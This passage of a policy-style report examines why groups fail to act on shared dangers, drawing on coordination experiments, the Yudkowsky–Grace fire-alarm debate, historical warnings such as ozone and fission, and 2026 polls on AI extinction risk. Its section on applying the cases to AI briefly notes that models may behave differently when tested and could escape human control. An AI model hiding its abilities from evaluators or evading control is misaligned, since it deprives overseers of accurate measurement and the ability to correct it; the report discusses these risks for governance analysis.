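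The two middle rows show forms of mutual knowledge. Telling the butcher what the baker knew seems to have made little difference, but a public announcement made a large difference. This suggests that a government warning others about an AI risk would gain more from announcing a finding in front of all its partners than from adding another round of confidential confirmations.

Publicity can instead discourage people from acting when one volunteer is enough. In a 2016 study, Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker varied what people in groups of two or five were told about who knew that somebody needed help. When the need was common knowledge, people in the larger groups were less willing to help, as in the older bystander experiments. A public warning might therefore lead two governments to withdraw a model together, yet leave each waiting for the other to pay for a test that would benefit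 both.

### Paying to avert a common loss

Many measures against a shared danger need contributions from several parties, each of whom would like the others to pay more. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, created such a situation with real money. Students in groups of six began with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's joint account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing their remaining money, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group. The students knew this probability from the start.

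Each student's fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what each student could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Probability of loss | All pay €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Groups facing a 10% or 50% risk generally missed the target. Missing it made sense at 10%, and at 50% they had nothing to gain on average by paying. At 90% paying was clearly the better choice, but only half of the groups reached €120. The rest narrowly missed it, which was worse than giving up at the start. A group that stopped at €114 had spent nearly as much as a successful one, and each member could expect to keep only about €2.

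The danger, its probability and the price of avoiding it were common knowledge in these groups, but the students had not agreed on who would pay. In the last rounds, each student could still hope that somebody else would make up the difference. Governments could be in the same position once an AI risk is widely recognised if they have not agreed beforehand how to divide the cost of responding.

Some players contributed even when they had little chance of success. Anna Dreber, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that this was probably because they had read about the dangers of climate change beforehand. If she is right, the results reflect the students' views on climate change as well as the game's payoffs.

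### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Milinski's game, everyone knew that €120 would be enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew where a dangerous threshold lay with groups that knew only its possible range. The great majority of groups with a known threshold contributed enough to stay safe, while most groups with an uncertain threshold contributed so little that catastrophe was inevitable. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

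Suppose ten players can each give up to €20, and each will lose €30 if the group gives less than a certain amount. If everyone knows that the amount is €100, this is an assurance game. Everyone giving €10 is an equilibrium, because when the other nine have given €10 each, the tenth player saves €30 by giving €10 as well. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach €100 alone.

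If the players know only that the required amount is between €50 and €150, with every value equally likely, each extra euro within this range lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That saves each player €0.30 on average, or €3 across all ten, so a self-interested player keeps the euro even though giving it would benefit the group. If all gave €15, they would be safe, and each would lose half as much as in a catastrophe, but each would do better still by leaving the others to pay. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If the loss could equally well be €20 or €40, players who know that they need €100 still have the same reason to contribute.

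The width of the range decides which game the players are in.

| Possible thresholds | What one more euro saves the giver |
|---|---|
| €50 to €150 | €0.30 |
| €75 to €125 | €0.60 |
| €90 to €110 | €1.50 |

In this example, giving is worthwhile only when the range is less than €30 wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction that behaviour changes sharply at such a dividing line. Groups facing wide uncertainty almost always failed to avoid catastrophe, while those facing narrow uncertainty avoided it much more often.

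Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. Research that narrows the uncertainty may not increase cooperation at first. In the example, reducing the width of the range from €100 to €50 leaves every player with the same reason to hold back, and cooperation becomes worthwhile only after a further reduction. Governments that paid for such research might conclude too early that it had failed.

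Coordinating on AI risks is harder still, because developers do not know the odds, whereas the players in these experiments knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) examined how groups behave without that knowledge. Groups did worst under those conditions, though early and credible commitments to contribute helped. The paper also cites evidence that people who share a resource of uncertain size tend to overestimate it and take too much. AI developers who made the same mistake would overestimate their distance from a dangerous threshold.

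Players who did not know the threshold also made weaker promises and fell short of them. They pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then gave less than they had pledged, whereas the proposals, pledges and contributions of players who knew the threshold matched closely. The players contributed to avoid the catastrophe beyond the threshold. Governments could agree on a red line for AI development, but crossing an agreed line does not in itself bring a catastrophe, so the agreement would not recreate the conditions of the successful groups unless crossing the line carried a loss of its own, such as a penalty.

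### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) brought the smoke-filled room experiment into the debate about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote it in response to people who wanted to delay work on the problem until AGI was closer.

He begins by pointing out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people who sit still in smoke will walk out when an alarm rings. He argues that the alarm works by creating common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. People in the smoke believe they are unsure about the fire, when they are really worried about what others will think.

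Yudkowsky then argues that no event before AGI itself will do the same for AI, because each sign will be open to argument. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. He expects this to keep happening, because machines will tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A sceptic can therefore always reply that the task was easier than it looked.

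Experts are poorly placed to settle such disputes. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told Orville that it was 50 years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can be so wrong, those outside the leading project will know even less. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. Only two answered, hesitantly, although most of the panel had just agreed that AGI was very far off.

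He adds that sceptics are waiting for signs that will come too late. Some will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it themselves, or when their own work stops feeling difficult. Others are waiting for a system that seems intelligent in conversation. A reader who commented on the essay after ChatGPT appeared thought the chatbot had met this last condition, and asked whether AGI had arrived or his perception was wrong.

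Yudkowsky concludes that waiting for an alarm amounts to never acting. He asks anyone who feels too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years to imagine that everyone else also put the chance at 50% and agreed that it was time for a certain policy. If they would then feel comfortable acting, he argues, their uncertainty was not about AI.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that embarrassment discourages caution, but doubts that fire alarms remove the embarrassment. In the film of Abrams' experiment, a smoke alarm was ringing, but the person sitting with actors stayed put. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.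 Grace is unsure how much social pressure explains those deaths.

She thinks alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep and give a nervous person something to cite besides their own judgement. In schools and offices they also carry authority, because anyone who stays inside has to argue with whoever runs the building. Whoever wrote the evacuation rule did it calmly, long before any fire, so they risked no embarrassment by being cautious.

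Grace thinks that, without an alarm, people rarely sit in silence until they die. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next less awkward. Once a few people have left the building, those still inside can join them instead of going alone. This resembles the chain of thresholds that Granovetter described, and it doesn't require everyone to learn the truth at the same moment. Grace says that society has acted on several dangers in this gradual way, including the hole in the ozone layer.

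She also questions whether the students in groups were the ones who erred. People may be too jumpy when alone, and being with others may correct that. People also hide reactions other than fear. She would find it just as hard to walk out of a silent room if banknotes were falling outside the window, or to wear a cape in public. The students may have been reluctant to do anything unusual while others watched, in which case the experiment shows no special bias against caution.

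She therefore proposes that institutions write cautious rules in advance and give someone the authority to stop a project, as a fire warden can clear a building. She also suggests that small groups discuss a worry before it goes to a large meeting. People who want an alarm for AI should, in her view, build one by agreeing on measurable signs and the response to each before anyone has a reason to play down the signs.

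One reader of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that the rarity of natural alarms supports Yudkowsky's argument. If most dangers lack a mechanism for creating common knowledge, and building one takes substantial resources, then societies will usually face dangers without such a mechanism. Grace's own observation that people have to build fire alarms also supports this argument. The two writers disagree mainly about how well gradual escalation works in the meantime.

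### Which steps the experiments support

The experiments are good evidence that people may react more slowly to an ambiguous danger when others are present. Yudkowsky said he had read a number of replications and found the effect very large, though he allowed that it might still fail to hold up. The videos of street conflicts show that people in a crowd often do act when the emergency is obvious, which limits how far the claim extends.

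His explanation is weaker, because the smoke experiment did not measure embarrassment and the participants denied that others had influenced them. In the seizure experiment, people held back even though nobody could watch them. Pluralistic ignorance probably played a part in the smoke-filled room, but diffusion of responsibility and ordinary deference could produce similar results. This matters because a survey showing that colleagues are worried would help officials who fear looking foolish, but could reassure those who assume that a colleague will deal with the problem.

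The baker's game supports the idea that public news prompts joint action far more often than private news, but it does not show that the news must arrive as a single unmistakable event. Bakers with mutual knowledge took the risk nearly half the time, so partial recognition had a substantial effect, much as Grace would expect. However, the threshold experiments suggest that even gradual and widespread concern may not lead to cooperation while the location of the danger remains uncertain.

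No laboratory result bears on Yudkowsky's forecast that every sign of AGI will be disputed, because that depends on what AI systems do and how people interpret it. His conclusion also concerns AGI as a whole, whereas many joint measures respond to narrower dangers. For example, an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a hospital could be undeniable even if experts still disagreed about how close AGI was.

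### From students to governments and companies

Most participants in these experiments played for small sums, or for none, and finished within hours. A minister who withdraws a popular AI model risks her career, and a company that stops training may lose billions. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but they also increase the reward for leaving the sacrifice to others. Short games also leave little time for reputation, threats or treaties to develop. Dreber thought groups that failed in Milinski's game might do better if they played it again. Governments can practise repeatedly on small AI incidents, but not on a catastrophe.

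States and companies are also groups rather than single players. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came closer to real negotiations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. As the title indicates, extortionate strategies prevailed. A player using such a strategy does better than the others while leaving them little choice but to cooperate. Negotiators who answer to voters or shareholders may face pressure to behave this way, which an experiment with six separate individuals cannot show.

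The results conflict most clearly with theory on the effect of confirmations. In Rubinstein's email game, both sides should wait no matter how many messages they have exchanged, yet nearly half of the bakers took the risk after one or two messages. De Freitas and colleagues offer a possible explanation: people credit each other with more knowledge than the facts justify. When their two cartoon guards could not see each other at all, participants still rated their confidence that one guard had beliefs about the other's knowledge at 30 to 36 out of 100. Two of the three researchers made a similar error while designing the study, and the third caught it.

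Such errors can help people cooperate, but only if both sides make them. Suppose two governments each act with a probability of 45%, roughly the rate among bakers with mutual knowledge. Both will act about 20% of the time, but nearly half the time one will act alone, which is the worst outcome for that government. Governments may also be less prone to the helpful error than students are, because a ministry employs lawyers and analysts to ask what happens if the other side fails to act. The more thoroughly they do this, the closer the ministry comes to the players in Rubinstein's game.

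## Historical cases from other hazards

Five episodes from outside AI show how governments, companies and scientists responded to early warnings: damage to the ozone layer, COVID-19, the discovery of nuclear fission, the year-2000 computer problem and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. For each, the questions are when the first credible warning came, who knew of it, how long recognition took, what people had prepared, and what happened. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) drew on similar questions about when early warnings came and when officials acted.

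### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Few people reacted to their published paper until the two men called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) report in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* that consumers then organised boycotts, and that the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFC propellants while other countries did not.

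Progress then stalled for about a decade. Estimates of the likely damage swung widely from year to year, and according to *Vienna Convention at 40*, by the Ozone Secretariat of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis. Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, also saw that the effect of the early bans was fading. By 1983, production of the two main CFCs was 21% below its 1974 peak. But in *Facing a Distant Threat* (1985), Tolba pointed out that a 51% fall in aerosol use since 1976 had hidden a 36% rise in other uses, and that production had grown by about 7% in the latest year.

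He was speaking in March 1985 at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, an agreement to protect the ozone layer. The convention committed governments to "appropriate measures" and to cooperation on research and monitoring. It contained no binding controls or targets, according to Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change (*Vienna Convention*). That May, British scientists reported an unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

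The convention made those cuts easier by separating what governments agreed on from what still divided them. They had failed to settle the cuts before Vienna, so they signed up to general duties and asked UNEP to reopen talks on a CFC protocol, aiming for 1987. When the ozone hole appeared, governments did not have to argue about whether to negotiate, which forum to use or whose scientific assessments to rely on. The convention already provided for protocols, and the delegates knew one another's positions.

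The talks also turned separate national concerns into a shared one. In a December 1986 International Herald Tribune article, reproduced with Tolba's speech, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, said his main aim for that month's meeting in Geneva was to get the other parties to recognise officially that more joint action was urgent. They did so, but the parties still disagreed about how much to do. The United States wanted a freeze followed by a cut of about 95%, while the European Community had only just moved from a production limit 30% above current levels to a freeze on two of the five main gases.

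The Montreal Protocol also started with what was possible. Its parties can speed up the cuts for gases already on the list by a decision that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification. They have done so repeatedly, and the world has now phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

It is hard to say how much of this the convention caused. The ozone hole may have created the urgency by itself, although The Open University reports that some negotiators thought it played little part, and the Montreal Protocol came before there was evidence that CFCs had caused the hole. A framework agreement does not guarantee deep cuts. Governments signed one on climate change in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol five years later. Willi and colleagues cite an estimate that the Montreal Protocol, though not designed to limit climate change, cut greenhouse gas emissions five times as much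 as Kyoto's first phase would have if every country had complied.

Willi and colleagues argue that the delay also made the ozone hole worse and its recovery later, because manufacturers could have begun replacing many CFCs in 1975 with technology they already had. They do not call the delay unreasonable, since scientists at the time did not expect noticeable damage until the middle of the twenty-first century.

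### COVID-19, December 2019 to March 2020

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Within weeks, newspapers around the world were covering the outbreak. Governments had prepared for such an event. In 2005 they had agreed the International Health Regulations, which allow the WHO to declare a public health emergency of international concern, and many countries had their own pandemic plans.

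The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January 2020 but did not recommend declaring an emergency. The declaration came eight days later. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) reports that a panel later found detection had been quick by the standards of earlier outbreaks, but many countries took minimal action even after the declaration. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Many governments waited to see what would happen, then competed for protective equipment once they needed it.

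On 11 March the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. That word had no standing in the regulations, as The Conversation's *Too late, already bolted* points out, but it made a much greater impression than the formal declaration had. Spain and France locked down within a week, though the WHO's announcement was not the only cause. Hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, and Italy had locked down nationally two days before the announcement.

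The 41 days between the two announcements mattered because infections were growing exponentially. If they had doubled every five days, they would have grown nearly 300-fold in that time.

The January declaration resembled the loudspeaker in the baker's game, since every government heard it and knew that the others had too. Yet it had little effect. According to the Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021), the panel found that governments did not understand that this was the strongest alarm the WHO could raise. The bakers knew what a high price meant and what to do about it, whereas health ministries had common knowledge of the declaration but no shared understanding of what it required of them.

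Preparation and experience seem to have made a difference. The panel praised several countries in Asia and the Pacific for acting early, although they had received the same warning as everyone else. Some of them, such as South Korea and Singapore, had dealt with dangerous coronaviruses before and had built up their testing and tracing systems.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Szilard complained that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

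In January 1939 Leo Szilard heard that German scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if the neutrons were found. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a more tentative letter, which suggested that some steps might be necessary and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on any. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his uranium research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that the neutrons existed.

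Szilard and his friends then came close to an agreement. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision to delay the Columbia papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. On 31 March Szilard's group asked Joliot to join. His team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. Szilard explained that the reported result was different and harmless. Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

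Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, needed money for research on nuclear power and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. He might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written.

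Most of the physicists were in an assurance game, in which each would keep results secret only if the others did. One refusal was therefore enough to end the plan, and Columbia released its papers. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split nucleus. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which led to official research programmes in both countries.

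A second attempt to delay publication of sensitive fission research succeeded in June 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had joined a publications committee of the US National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His group would circulate sensitive papers privately and publish them later with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research. Breit had an official position and needed the agreement of only a few editors, but the main change was the war. German troops were by then pursuing the defeated French army, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist in California, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

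Secrecy still had some value despite the delay. Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs showed that carbon would work in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish the figure. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

### The year-2000 problem

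Many early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. Computers running uncorrected programs might read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900 and miscalculate interest, pensions or maintenance dates. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971. Few managers listened, because they expected to replace their software long before 2000. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought the problem to a wider audience in 1993 with an article in the trade newspaper Computerworld.

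Each company had good reason to repair its own computers, so this was an easier problem than persuading physicists to stay silent. But a bank with perfect software could still fail if its suppliers or other banks had done nothing. Companies were reluctant to say how ready they were because customers might sue if those statements turned out to be wrong. In October 1998 the US Congress gave legal protection to companies' good-faith statements about readiness. That December, coordinators from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations, and an international centre for sharing information opened two months later. Wall Street firms ran joint tests with their clocks set forward.

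Estimates of worldwide spending on fixing the Y2K bug ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States lost data from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the effort was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that countries and small businesses that had done very little got through the new year about as well as those that had spent heavily. He thought it would often have been cheaper to repair faults after they appeared. Defenders of the effort reply that the countries that did least also relied less on computers, and that many received corrected software from international suppliers whose other customers had paid for the work. Programmers had also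 found and repaired many real faults before the new year.

Both sides can be partly right. The fault was real, and simultaneous failures at banks and power companies could have been much harder to repair than separate ones. This was a good reason to check the most important systems, but not necessarily to replace every office computer.

### Swine flu, 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), explain why experts were worried. New strains had typically caused a few cases at the end of one flu season and an epidemic in the next. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and popular theories about flu cycles suggested that another was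 due at about that time.

The US government could act quickly because it had a standing committee on vaccines and an industry able to make them. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. He later said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." Vaccinations began in October. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, so the government suspended the campaign. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, and the feared epidemic did not occur.

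The campaign was wrong in hindsight, but the decision could still have been reasonable when it was made. Federal and local agencies spent about $124 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the American economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the campaign was worth its financial cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%, even without counting the lives it might have saved. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew.

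One member of the vaccine committee suggested a more cautious option, making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. In 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks. But storage would have let the government prepare without injecting anyone, and evidence against a severe epidemic was already emerging. When researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill.

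### The intervals compared

The table shows how long each warning took to gain wide recognition and what the people who had to respond could already draw on.

| Case | First credible warning | Wide recognition | Interval | In place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | June 1974 | December 1986 | 12½ years | UNEP research programme, then the Vienna Convention |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 11 March 2020 | 10 weeks | International regulations, national plans |
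| Fission | February 1939 | June 1940 | 16 months | Almost nothing |
| Year 2000 | 1971 | December 1998 | About 27 years | Almost nothing until 1998 |
| Swine flu | Late January 1976 | 24 March 1976 | 8 weeks | Vaccine committee and manufacturers |

The recognition dates are matters of judgement. Counting from de Jager's article shortens the year-2000 interval to about five years, and counting from Szilard's first proposal lengthens the fission interval to about five years.

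An interval also has to be compared with how fast the danger develops. A twelve-year delay was more tolerable for ozone depletion than a ten-week delay was for COVID-19. Quick recognition does not prove good judgement either, since the shortest interval was for the threat that did not materialise.

### Which warnings people remember

History seems to teach that people should act on warnings sooner, partly because writers favour cases in which the warning was correct. Suppose 20 out of 100 warnings are correct, and historians write about 90% of the correct ones but only 10% of the false ones. Their books will contain 18 real dangers and 8 false alarms. A reader would conclude that about 70% of warnings are correct, when the true figure is 20%.

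The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the best-known collection of historical cases, found many early warnings that authorities ignored and some that were "loud and late". Every case was a false negative, meaning a real danger against which nobody took preventive action in time. The editors had invited industry to suggest false positives, in which governments acted against a danger that did not exist, but received no suitable examples.

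In the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap by collecting 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger was absent. Only four cases qualified: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence for another third was still unsettled.

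This is good evidence that critics of regulation exaggerate the number of false alarms. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the list includes only disputed cases. The definition also leaves out false warnings that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the claim does not count as a regulatory false positive, but vaccination rates in Britain fell because of it. Someone deciding whether to believe a new warning needs to know about such cases too.

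Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives should not prevent precaution where it is warranted. They argue that false positives tend to be easier to correct, affect fewer people, and can have useful side effects, such as the national disease surveillance system that followed the swine flu campaign. The argument is strongest for measures that a government can reverse, but even these can do permanent harm. The swine flu campaign caused deaths, although officials stopped it within months.

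### When prevention looks unnecessary

A successful response removes the evidence that it was needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full compliance with the Montreal Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States, but nobody can identify the people who would have had them. In 1994, seven years after the protocol, a book by Joseph Bast and two co-authors treated the destruction of the ozone layer as an exaggerated scare. Hansen and Tickner included ozone depletion among the 88 cases they examined and classed it as a real risk.

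The opposite mistake is to credit prevention whenever nothing happens. One check is whether people without protection were harmed. In 1976 about 160 million Americans were not vaccinated against swine flu, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so vaccination cannot explain its absence. The same comparison is less conclusive for the Y2K computer bug, because countries that had done little to prepare still benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

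Another check is to examine the danger before removing it. Programmers who set a computer's clock forward could see whether it failed, then repair it and repeat the test. AI developers could similarly record what a model can do before and after they add a safeguard. Even a careful record would show only that the model had a dangerous ability, not how often people would have used it to cause harm.

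Officials who prevent a disaster may get no credit and face complaints about the cost, as those who worked on the year-2000 problem did. Their successors then have less reason to act early on the next warning.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The year-2000 effort had a deadline that nobody could dispute or postpone. This helped to justify the cost of preparing, because everyone knew when the work would end. Even the swine flu planners knew when the next flu season would begin. Nobody knows when an AI system might escape human control, so a company can always argue that there is time to develop one more model.

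The ozone negotiators had no such date, but they could measure the problem. Instruments recorded the amount of ozone overhead, and governments could count the tonnes of CFCs each country produced. Forecasts varied, but there was no disagreement about what to measure. AI has no comparable measure of danger, because models may behave differently when tested and computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what they can do.

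Substitutes also made the ozone agreement much cheaper. In 1976 well over half of CFC sales were for cosmetic and convenience sprays, a use that North America had nearly eliminated by 1978. Chemical companies could later sell replacements for many of the other uses. There is no equally capable general-purpose AI model to switch to that everyone agrees is safe. For narrower dangers, a partial substitute may exist, such as a model that refuses to help with pathogens but still helps with other medical research. That would make an agreement on biological misuse easier to reach than one on a general slowdown.

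Of the five cases, fission is probably the closest to AI. A few rival groups were making discoveries quickly, the experts disagreed about whether the danger was real, and anyone who held back risked losing credit and funding to rivals who didn't. Restraint was easier for the physicists because most of the important results passed through a handful of journals whose editors could stop them, whereas a company can train and use a powerful model without submitting anything to an editor. Even so, it took a world war to persuade the physicists to hold back, and their agreement covered only one side of the war.

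The ozone agreement is a more hopeful precedent for an AI treaty. The Vienna Convention's main contribution was a negotiating process that was ready when new evidence arrived. The Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later, which was fast for diplomacy and acceptable for gases that take decades to do their damage. AI systems can change substantially in a few months, so an AI agreement that left all measures to a later protocol could produce them too late. Governments would need to agree on some of the first steps in advance, including how each would respond to a particular warning. They had no such agreement when the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020.

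## Surveys and public statements on AI risk

In September 2026, the head of one leading AI company called for slower development, the heads of three others publicly agreed, and most Americans polled said AI might destroy humanity. Widespread concern does not make a risk common knowledge unless people also know how concerned others are. Pollsters have often asked people what they believe about AI, but researchers have seldom asked them what they think others believe.

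### Public opinion in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. Cato did not name the poll, but the figures match a survey of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First ran online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) splits the 46% into 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Cato's paraphrase is slightly stronger than these answers, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that a moderate risk without thinking extinction moderately likely.

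Other polls from the same weeks produced very different figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

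| Poll | All who expressed worry | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 63% saw at least a moderate risk | 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty |
| Quinnipiac | 73% were at least somewhat concerned | 38% were very concerned |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | No comparable figure | 33% saw a high risk |

Polls differ much less in how many people give the strongest answers. About a third of American adults, or slightly more, seem seriously worried about extinction. More worry about nearer dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

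Support for a pause also depends on the choices offered. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in an October AP-NORC poll.

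Opinion has become more partisan. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Politico's poll shows a smaller gap, with 72% of left-wing voters and 61% of right-wing voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

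Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 people in each country. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, between 55% and 65% in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. In Russia, the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that over 60% called them justified, although its own figures of 18% "definitely" and 41% "probably" add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated.

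### What AI researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. The paper's own survey, which 4,260 researchers completed in June and July 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation, and 4% mentioned alignment or control.

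Both results can be right. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud may well name fraud as her main worry. The open question shows which risks researchers put first, but reveals little about how likely they think the others are. Fewer than one in ten of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

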